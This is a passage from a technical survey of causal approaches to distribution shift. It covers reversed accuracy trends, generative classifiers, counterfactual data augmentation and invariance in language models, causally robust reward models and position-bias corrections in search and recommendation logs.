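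When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared. They found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, with a clear trade-off on Waterbirds, the pasted-bird images from the first section.

This is a problem for DomainBed's first selection rule, which picks settings by their accuracy on the training domains. Where the slope is negative, the rule discards the models that would do best in the new domain. It may then be impossible to compare ERM fairly with an invariance method without some information about the shift.

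### Images on which better models do worse

An average over many images can also hide a downward slope. Suppose improving a model raises its accuracy from 60% to 90% on three quarters of the new images and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Its average accuracy still rises from 60% to 77.5%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data:

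$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big)\quad\text{with exactly } S \text{ examples in } s$$

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, with a penalty if they do not sum to $S$.

On Terra Incognita, with one camera location as the new domain, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a chosen subset of 1,000. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). (An appendix gives a weaker average of −0.46 over repeated samples of the same number of X-rays.) The next table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed in each dataset. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models cannot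 dominate it.

| Dataset | Correlation, all new data | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (text) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
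| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

CivilComments consists of online comments that models have to classify as toxic or not. The religions, races and other groups that the comments mention shift between distributions. Its result is among the strongest, so the effect is not confined to images. PACS is close to a negative result. Its subset is tiny, and the rank correlation there is positive.

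### Could the search have produced the effect?

OODSelect chooses examples because they lower the correlation, so we should expect some reversal even if the data contain no spurious features. Salaudeen and colleagues made several checks.

They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations above, so the reversal isn't an accident of the models that guided the search. It also appeared, though more weakly, when the two sets of models came from different families of network, such as convolutional networks in one and vision transformers in the other.

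Random subsets kept roughly the same correlation as the full data, except when they were very small. This rules out subset size as the explanation, though there was no reason to expect random selection to reverse the correlation.

To see whether OODSelect was just finding difficult cases, they also tested the examples that the most models got wrong. On 1,000 such images from Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.24, much weaker than OODSelect's −0.77. For the smallest subsets it was exactly zero in most datasets, probably because almost every model got every example wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. The check fails for hospital 5 in Camelyon17, where the rank correlation was −0.74 for the 2,500 most misclassified images and 0.26 for the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

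The rank correlations are also a reason for caution about the headline figures. On the 1,000 Terra Incognita images, the rank correlation was only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. The 1,500-image subset is better evidence because both measures are clearly negative there.

None of these checks can distinguish a spurious feature from a wrong label. If a coyote is mislabelled as a dog, a good model will classify it as a coyote and be marked wrong, while a weak model will sometimes mistake it for a dog and be marked right. Such images produce a negative correlation that holds for any new set of models. The same would happen if the new hospital had a different standard for an abnormal X-ray. Comparing with the most misclassified images does not solve this problem, because weak models get some mislabelled images "right".

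It would help to know what the chosen examples have in common. The chosen Terra Incognita images included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, whereas the rest looked more like the training data. Among the X-rays, 68% of the chosen cases had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall, a real but modest difference. Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe the subsets, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

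Even a genuine reversal would not show that a causal method would win. It shows that accuracy on familiar data is a bad guide for those examples. The study did not compare causal methods with ERM, and a model could do relatively well on the subset for reasons unrelated to causes. The same models that fail on the subset are also the best on the new domain as a whole. Whether to give up some average accuracy to protect the cases in the subset depends on the cost of each error, which could be high if they are patients with a particular disease. (Pretrained image-text models showed no reversal on the image subsets, but they may have seen these public datasets in training.)

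### Label noise can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, reversed the line. They used satellite images of 30 kinds of site, arranged so that the region of the world predicted the label in training, and gave half of the training images noisy labels. They trained more than 400 networks with different sizes and settings. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the original test set. The line sloped upwards when the labels were clean and, less steeply, when they were noisy but training stopped before the networks had memorised them.

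The line reversed only when the data had both label noise and the spurious correlation. Sanyal and colleagues explain the role of noise with a linear model. To memorise a wrong label, a classifier has to use features irrelevant to the task, because the relevant ones indicate the correct label. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 irrelevant features with variance 1. On familiar data, their combined effect averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a new domain shifts each feature by 0.4 in the unfavourable direction, the effects add up to $100\times0.05\times0.4=2$, enough to overturn a prediction that was correct by a margin of 1.

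In their simulations, adding training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. Cleaner labels and shorter training should therefore help, and neither requires a causal model. So a downward line is a sign that a model is using its inputs wrongly, but it does not identify the cause.

### Classifiers that model the image

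Where models do rely on a harmful cue, one remedy is to make them learn about the rest of the picture as well. An ordinary classifier learns $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns $P(X \mid Y)$, how images with a given label look, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify a picture of a bird, they added noise to it and had the model remove the noise twice, once given the label "landbird" and once given "waterbird". They chose the label that gave the smaller error. For text, they trained a language model to predict a comment word by word after a marker for its label, and chose the label that made the comment most probable.

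They compared these with ordinary classifiers on five datasets. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the shifted score is the accuracy on the worst group. For Camelyon17, it is the accuracy at a new hospital, and for FMoW, a set of satellite images, it is the accuracy in the worst region in later years. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to spot blond hair, which few of the men have. All figures are percentages.

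| Dataset | Familiar data, ERM | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data, ERM | Shifted data, best of three other methods | Shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

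The generative classifier had the best score on shifted data every time, without any information about the cue. On Waterbirds and FMoW, its accuracy on familiar and shifted data falls on the same line as that of the ordinary models, so its gain there goes with higher accuracy overall. On CelebA and CivilComments, it did better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict, but on CivilComments it lost almost 11 points of accuracy on familiar data. On CelebA, giving the two hair colours equal weight in training did nearly as well.

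The image models were also much larger than the ordinary classifiers, with 395 million parameters against 26 million for the smallest. But larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues trained the same network as a generative classifier and as an ordinary one. The generative version scored 61.4% on the worst group and the ordinary version 35.7%. The ordinary version scored 35.4% when they also trained it to predict the text without using the label.

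They attribute the generative model's advantage to differences in training. Once an ordinary classifier can label the typical pictures confidently from the background, its loss on them is close to zero, so it learns little more from them and then memorises the exceptions. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so it keeps learning about the bird. Measurements on CivilComments are consistent with this explanation. The ordinary network soon stopped learning from the typical comments, whereas the generative one kept learning from both typical and untypical comments.

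The earlier anti-causal argument does not fully apply here, because it assumes that $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same when the label produces the image. In Waterbirds part of $P(X \mid Y)$ changes, since the rule for pairing birds with backgrounds differs between training and test. A generative model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would still use the background as evidence. Shown a waterbird on land, it would predict "waterbird" only if the bird alone made that label more than 95% likely. A perfect ordinary classifier would give the same answers, since both would compute the true $P(Y \mid X)$ for the training distribution. The generative model's advantage therefore comes from what each model learns from limited data.

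Li and colleagues' simulations support this. When the core feature was almost always reliable, a simple generative classifier gave hardly any weight to the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When the core feature was four times as noisy, logistic regression did better on both familiar and shifted data. So generative classifiers favour whichever feature predicts the label most consistently, and that feature may not be causal. They are also slow, because the model has to process each image many times for every possible label, and Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high".

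### What other remedies need to know

Li and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch and without group labels, which would mark each training picture as, say, a waterbird on land. Both restrictions matter. Sagawa and colleagues' original study used a network pretrained on ImageNet, and ERM scored 60.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Their own method, group DRO, needs a group label for every training picture. Last-layer retraining, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, refits only the final layer of an ordinary network, using a smaller set in which every group is equally common.

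| Method | Pretrained | Group labels | Worst group, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 32.2% |
| Equal weight for each label | No | None | 31.6% |
| Extra weight for examples a first model got wrong | No | None | 32.9% |
| Generative classifier | No | None | 79.4% |
| ERM | Yes | None | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, strongly regularised | Yes | All training pictures | 84.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | A smaller held-out set | About 93% |

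The rows come from different studies, so small differences between them mean little. But last-layer retraining does so well that an ordinary pretrained network must already represent the bird. The network's main fault is in how it weighs the bird against the background. Giving equal weight to each label does not help on Waterbirds, because it leaves the link between bird and background unchanged. Giving extra weight to misclassified examples might have helped more if Li and colleagues had tuned it for accuracy on the worst group instead of overall accuracy.

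A newer form of robust optimisation replaces group labels with unlabelled pictures from the new domain. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) draw many random samples from the training set and fit a simple classifier to each. By chance, some samples contain more of the exceptions than others, so the classifiers rely on the background to different degrees. The researchers then train a final model to do well under the worst mixture of these classifiers, while allowing the new pictures to shift slightly. They report substantial improvements over well-known methods in tests including Waterbirds and CelebA. ERM uses no pictures from the new domain, so the extra data may account for part of any gain over it.

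None of these methods uses a causal graph, but group labels require some causal knowledge, because whoever writes them has to know which feature will stop being reliable. That is easy when the feature is a background or a colour. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Waterbirds and CelebA suit group-based methods because a simple feature shifts strongly, whereas the shifts in DomainBed are subtle and spread over many features. At a new camera location, the light, angle and vegetation all change at once, so nobody can say which groups to label.

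## Language: do gains come from causal structure or from better data?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies whether a premise makes a hypothesis true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a network on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset. It chose the right label 69.0% of the time, twice as often as a constant guess, even though the right label depends on the premise. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses knew which label each one had to fit, and their wording reflected it. For example, "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions. When other workers rewrote the premises to change the correct labels but left the hypotheses the same, the network's accuracy fell to 15.4%, less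 than half that of a constant guess.

Models that see both sentences also use shortcuts. They tend to answer "entailment" when the sentences share most of their words, although "the dog chased the cat" does not entail "the cat chased the dog". Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that models trained on SNLI were right on fewer than 10% of the non-entailment pairs in a test designed to make this shortcut fail.

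The problem also affects newer models. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on made-up biographies in which a person's surname predicted other facts about them. The stronger this link, the less accurately the models recalled facts about people in the training data, and the less often they answered "I don't know" about people outside it. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. In GPT-5 and three other models, confidence rose with how often the things named in the question and answer appeared together on Wikipedia, even when the answer was wrong.

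Most remedies that researchers have tried add something to the training data, such as edited texts, extra labels or text written by another model. Any gain may therefore come from the added material rather than from causal structure.

### Tests that contain the same shortcut

As with images, a new dataset may not break the correlation that a model relies on. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They took five popular models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, and trained several more themselves. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it cannot. They measured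 how much each model relied on the shortcut by comparing its accuracy on the two parts.

They used this to rank the models by reliance on shortcuts, and compared that ranking with rankings by accuracy on other datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. It was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, 0.70 for SQuAD's own (in-distribution) validation data, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions therefore put about 55% of pairs in the same order as reliance on shortcuts did, compared with 85% for accuracy on SQuAD. The top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the model that relied on them least.

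One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA lost about 16% of its accuracy when the shortcuts did not work, while one trained on SQuAD lost about 3%. But TriviaQA produced a model as dependent on shortcuts as the SearchQA one and was still the best test, so a dataset's value for training is a poor guide to its value for testing. The study covers only shortcuts that were already known.

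### Editing a text to change its label

Kaushik and colleagues proposed counterfactually augmented data to stop models from relying on shortcuts. They asked crowd workers to edit each text just enough to change its label, for example by turning a negative film review into a positive one. Combining the original and edited texts for training should remove the correlation between the label and whatever the workers left unchanged. Suppose "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 70 negative and 30 positive. If workers reverse the opinion in each but keep the word, they produce 70 positive and 30 negative reviews. In the combined data, "horror" appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts the label.

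They compared models trained on 1,700 original reviews plus their edited versions with models trained on 3,400 original reviews. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Test data | Original reviews only | Original and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
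| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The last three rows matter most because nobody had edited those texts. The four other model types tested also did better on these datasets, with one small exception. Both training sets were the same size, so extra data cannot explain the gain. However, the edited reviews took more annotation effort, about five minutes of a worker's time each, whereas the original reviews already had labels.

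On NLI, the same approach did not improve generalisation. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on MNLI, which draws its sentences from a wider range of sources. Training on 8,300 original and edited pairs gave about the same accuracy as training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did beat training on only the 1,700 original pairs the workers started from, but that comparison does not control for the amount of training data.

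The edited set also had less varied wording, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. On a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the model trained on edited data did worse than even the model trained on the 1,700 original pairs.

### Why narrow edits can do harm

Joshi and He attribute these mixed results to what the workers chose to edit. In one example, the premise is that a lady is standing near her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If workers always change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore the number, just as it learns to ignore "horror".

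We can calculate the effect in a small model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. Two dependable features, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and one unreliable cue, $s$, each have an average of $y$ in training, with independent normal noise of variance 1. If the edits reverse only $r_1$, then neither $r_2$ nor $s$ correlates with the label in the combined data, and least squares gives both a weight of zero. The resulting classifiers have these accuracies on unedited texts:

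| Training data | Features used | Cue as in training | Cue useless | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | $r_1, r_2, s$ | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Edits to $r_1$ only | $r_1$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits to $r_1$ and $r_2$ | $r_1, r_2$ | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Narrow edits give perfect stability, but they reduce accuracy unless the cue becomes misleading. Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model when the cue is useless at test time. There, training on edited data works worse than training on unedited data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the dependable signal.

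Their experiments with RoBERTa fit this explanation. They trained each model on 1,400 NLI examples and varied the kind of edit. A model trained only on edits that inserted words was 79.3% accurate on other insertions but 67.8% accurate on replaced words, compared with 75.2% on replaced words for a model trained on ordinary data. Including more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on MNLI. Edited NLI data beat ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. The edits also strengthened an old shortcut, predicting a contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation, because an even larger share of such hypotheses were contradictions in the edited data. On MNLI examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data.

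This may also be why film reviews gave better results than NLI. Reversing the opinion of a whole review usually means changing many phrases, whereas changing one word is often enough to change an NLI label. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied edits to texts for sentiment classification. In some settings, these worked better than people's minimal edits.

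### Edited data for current models

The experiments so far used models far weaker than today's, so they are now mostly of historical interest. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied counterfactual data for fine-tuning large language models. Recent results are mostly positive, but their controls are weaker than those in the 2020 experiments.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as containing no hallucination. For each training response, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a counterpart that should get the opposite verdict, and a second model checked it. The judge was trained both to assess single responses and to pick which of two meets the criterion. Its macro-F1, which weights both verdicts equally, averaged 90.4 over six criteria,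 compared with 87.9 for training on single responses alone.

The model in that comparison was not trained on the new pairs, so it had less training data and lacked the extra responses that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote. Another baseline used the same pairs to train a separate model, then averaged the two models' weights, and scored 86.6. This shows that joint training makes better use of the pairs, but not that the pairs help because they are counterfactual. The test responses also came from the same datasets as the training responses, so the gain is in ordinary accuracy, not robustness to distribution shift.

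*Macro* (2026) reports smaller benefits for text classification in several languages. Most of the improvement over an untuned model came from fine-tuning on the original data. Adding counterfactuals from the paper's own method helped a little on both datasets, while those from another method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Here too, the comparison was with the original data alone. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) includes a test on human-annotated counterfactuals, which is closer to a distribution shift. Augmented models were generally more robust on one topic-classification dataset, but models trained on edited texts have an obvious advantage on a test made of edited texts.

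### Counterfactual invariance

Instead of collecting edited texts, researchers can try to train a model that would give the same answer if someone edited them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this as follows. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. Counterfactual invariance means that changing $Z$ alone never changes the output of the predictor $f$. For any two values $a$ and $b$ of $Z$,

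$$f(X(a)) = f(X(b))$$

Nobody can check directly whether a predictor is invariant, because each review exists in only one version. But an invariant predictor must satisfy a condition that can be tested on ordinary data. The condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Predicting from a review whether the writer gave a film a good rating is an anti-causal task, because the writer's opinion produces the text. Suppose 80% of comedies but only 40% of horror films get good ratings, because fans of comedies are more generous. An ideal predictor ignores the genre and uses only the writer's opinion, which it identifies correctly 90% of the time. It will predict a good rating for 74% of the comedies and 42% of the horror films. A penalty on this difference would penalise a predictor that is already invariant. The right penalty compares the genres only among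 reviews with the same rating. In both genres, the predictor predicts a good rating for 90% of the films that got one and 10% of those that did not.

Now take a causal task, predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. They vote after reading it, so the text causes the label. $Z$ is the review's sentiment. Suppose that half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment, and that book buyers both write happier reviews and vote more generously. The shares of reviews voted helpful might then be:

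| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 50% |
| Negative | 50% | 10% |

A predictor that looks only at detail says "helpful" for half of the positive and half of the negative reviews, so a penalty on the overall difference leaves it alone. But among reviews that readers did vote helpful, 64% of the positive ones are detailed and 83% of the negative ones. Comparing reviews with the same label, the correct method for film ratings, would therefore punish the right predictor here. (If the link between sentiment and votes came from how someone selected the reviews, and not from a common cause, comparing within labels could be correct again.)

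Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The causal task was to predict helpfulness, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The label matched the review's sentiment 30% of the time in training and up to 80% of the time in the test domains. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the match increased, dropping below chance in the causal task. The penalty that suited the causal direction gave the best accuracy in the worst domain but somewhat reduced accuracy in the training domain. In the anti-causal task, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On MNLI, where the label causes the text because workers wrote hypotheses to fit it, the penalty that compares within labels greatly improved accuracy on the worst group, while the other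 penalty did not help.

All the models in each comparison trained on the same texts, so extra text cannot explain these gains. However, the penalties need a value of $Z$ for every training example, here a star rating or the presence of a negation, which the plain model did not use. Group DRO needs similar labels, so it would be a fairer comparison than the plain model. The two penalties used the same labels as each other, and the difference between their results is some of the clearest evidence in language that causal knowledge matters. But Veitch and colleagues created the shifts themselves, by choosing reviews and setting vote thresholds.

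Invariance can also discard useful information. If enthusiastic reviewers write more detailed reviews, some of the detail depends on sentiment, and a predictor that is invariant to sentiment cannot use that part, even if readers find it helpful in every domain.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and often learn to favour longer or neatly formatted answers even when they are no better.

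*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' approach to this problem by requiring the predicted reward to be independent of length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the representation into causal and non-causal parts, and the reward its model predicted for mathematical answers hardly varied with length. This result means little without a test of accuracy, because a model that gave every answer the same score would be even less sensitive to length.

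Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) report such tests for a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash name five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. Training on pairs of original and rewritten answers teaches the reward model which differences should change its score. To teach it which differences to ignore, they also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie.

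They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that creates new pairs by mixing existing answers to different questions. RewardBench tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. All the models in the table started from Gemma-2-9B.

| Reward model | Data like the training set | RewardBench | reWordBench |
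|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome, text by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Crome, text by Gemma-3-27B | Not reported | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Crome did best on both benchmarks without being more accurate on familiar data, so accuracy on the line does not fully explain its gain. RRM is a useful control for the quantity of data, because both methods enlarged the training set to about 3.5 times its original size. But RRM reuses existing answers, whereas Crome adds new text that reflects Gemini's judgement of what makes an answer good. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the text, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the gain comes from the causal method, but the drop suggests that much of the original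 lead came from using a stronger model to write the text.

Comparing versions of Crome gives better support for the design. All of them used text from Gemini, but every version that included ties did better than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers. Fully separating the effect of the design from that of Gemini's supervision would require a control in which Gemini wrote and ranked the same number of answers without being told to change one quality at a time.

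### Training on causal simulators

Researchers can also train language models to reason about causes explicitly. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention, or about what would have happened if something had been different. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on programs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names, using these answers to keep only the solutions that the model got right.

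| Model | Programs with meaningless names | Programs about medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The improvement carried over to medical programs, which the model had not trained on, and to descriptions of them in ordinary language. This is a kind of OOD generalisation, but the tasks test causal reasoning. The prompt contains the whole causal model, and the language model only has to work out the consequences. It doesn't have to discover which features of a text are stable, so a high score would not show that it had stopped relying on word overlap or surnames. Astorga and colleagues caution that their results do not guarantee that a model has learned fully invariant mechanisms.

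The main comparison is with the same model before training, so some of the gain may come from practice at tracing programs. Training on an equal number of programs without interventions or counterfactual questions would show how much the causal content adds.

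## Recommendation and retrieval: do gains survive outside the logged data?

Recommender systems pick songs, films or products for each user, and search engines rank pages for each query. Both learn largely from logs of what people clicked, bought or played. These logs are a biased record of what people like, because people could choose only from what the system displayed. Once deployed, a new model also has to score many items that the old system would not have displayed.

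### How a popular item outranks a preferred one

In the causal graph, a click depends on the user's taste, the item's qualities and exposure, since nobody clicks on an item they haven't seen. Exposure depends on the user's past behaviour and each item's popularity, which the deployed system uses to decide what to display and where. Taste also shaped the past behaviour, so it confounds the relation between what users see and what they click. Clicks also create a loop, because they make an item more popular and the system then displays it more.

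Suppose a music service has logged these figures for two songs:

| | Popular song | Niche song |
|---|---|---|
| Number of displays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Position in the list | First | Fifth |
| Listeners who notice it | 80% | 20% |
| Plays among those who notice it | 10% | 30% |
| Total plays | 80 | 6 |
| Plays per display | 8% | 6% |

The popular song gets more plays, both in total and per display, even though listeners who notice a song are three times as likely to play it if it is the niche one. A model trained on these plays would show the popular song even more often, which would increase its lead in the next log.

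Users' beliefs can also create unstable correlations. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) describe a shopper who wants a genuine vintage coat but can't see when it was made. Her guess depends on how much she trusts the shop, so the same photograph and description can lead to different choices in different shops. They prove that two users can produce identical data and still need different predictors in a new domain because they have different beliefs about what causes what, so the log alone is not enough to choose the right predictor for each user.

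### Weighting clicks by position

The usual correction for position is inverse propensity weighting. It assumes that people click on a result if they look at its position and find the result relevant. If $e_k$ is the probability that someone looks at position $k$, and $r$ is the probability that they find the result relevant, the probability of a click is $e_k r$. Let $c$ be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Dividing each click by $e_k$ gives

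$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{e_k}\right]=\frac{e_k\,r}{e_k}=r$$

so the weighted clicks measure relevance correctly on average. For the popular song, 80 plays divided by 0.8 makes 100, or 10% of displays. For the niche song, 6 divided by 0.2 makes 30, or 30%.

We can estimate the probabilities $e_k$ by comparing clicks on the same result in different positions. If it gets clicks 8% of the time in first place and 2% in fifth, we can infer that people look at fifth place a quarter as often as first. This works only if the result moved for reasons unrelated to who was searching.

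According to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), the weighted loss matches the loss under unbiased exposure only under suitable assumptions. Weighting cannot recover the appeal of an item that nobody saw. Correcting for position doesn't help either if the system chose the niche song's 100 listeners because they were likely to enjoy it. Large weights also make the estimates noisy. For example, if 1% of people look at a position, each click there counts 100 times.

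### The test on Baidu's search logs

Researchers had mostly tested such corrections on simulated clicks, often generated from the same model of user behaviour that the corrections assume. In 2022 the Chinese search company Baidu released logs from 1.2 billion real search sessions, plus about 397,000 query-document pairs that experts had rated for relevance. In Baidu's own experiments, none of four correction methods clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks.

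Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) revisited this result in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. A random ordering of the documents had scored higher than every model in the original experiments, which gave them reason to distrust those experiments. Over 20% of the documents were placeholders with no real content. The team removed these, estimated the position probabilities from the logs, and trained small ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions.

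Every correction method tested on click prediction improved it. Judged by the experts' ratings, the corrections improved the ranking barely or not at all, and some made it worse. The choices of loss function and input features each mattered far more.

They also trained six language models from scratch on a larger sample. The ranking score in the table is higher when a model places documents with high expert ratings near the top.

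| Training method | Error in predicting clicks | Ranking score on expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single results, no correction | 0.227 | 7.25 |
| Single results, learned position effect | 0.218 | 7.46 |
| Single results, inverse propensity weighting | 0.222 | 6.30 |
| Whole lists, no correction | Not applicable | 8.48 |
| Whole lists, inverse propensity weighting | Not applicable | 7.45 |
| Whole lists, weights learned jointly | Not applicable | 7.80 |

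Inverse propensity weighting improved click prediction over no correction but ranked documents worse than the random ordering, which scored about 6.69. The best model used no correction. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, beat every click-trained ranking model in the first set of experiments.

The logs do contain position bias, since four ways of estimating it gave similar answers. Hager and colleagues suggest other explanations. The models trained on results from the top ten, but the experts also rated documents from much further down, and only 12.7% of the experts' queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also disagree about what is relevant, in which case the corrections may have worked and the ratings would be the wrong test of them. Still, the study shows that better prediction of held-out clicks is weak evidence of better ranking.

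### COR: when a user's circumstances change

Position bias affects how the log records people's preferences. A recommender also has a problem when the preferences themselves change. If a user's income rises, for example, their purchase history still points to cheap products even though they may now prefer more expensive ones.

*Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats a change in a user's features, such as income, as an intervention. Its method, COR, separates preferences that depend on recorded features, as a taste for expensive brands might depend on income, from those that depend only on unrecorded traits, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. The second kind should persist when income changes.

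COR is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few hidden variables and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Its encoder infers the unrecorded traits from the user's history and features. Its decoder computes both kinds of preference and then the probability of choosing each item. When a feature changes, COR makes its recommendations in three steps:

1. It computes the unaffected preferences using the user's real history.
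2. It computes the affected preferences from the new features and an empty history, so that old purchases cannot influence them.
3. It combines the two to score every item.

If a few purchases from after the change are available, COR keeps the unaffected preferences and updates only the others.

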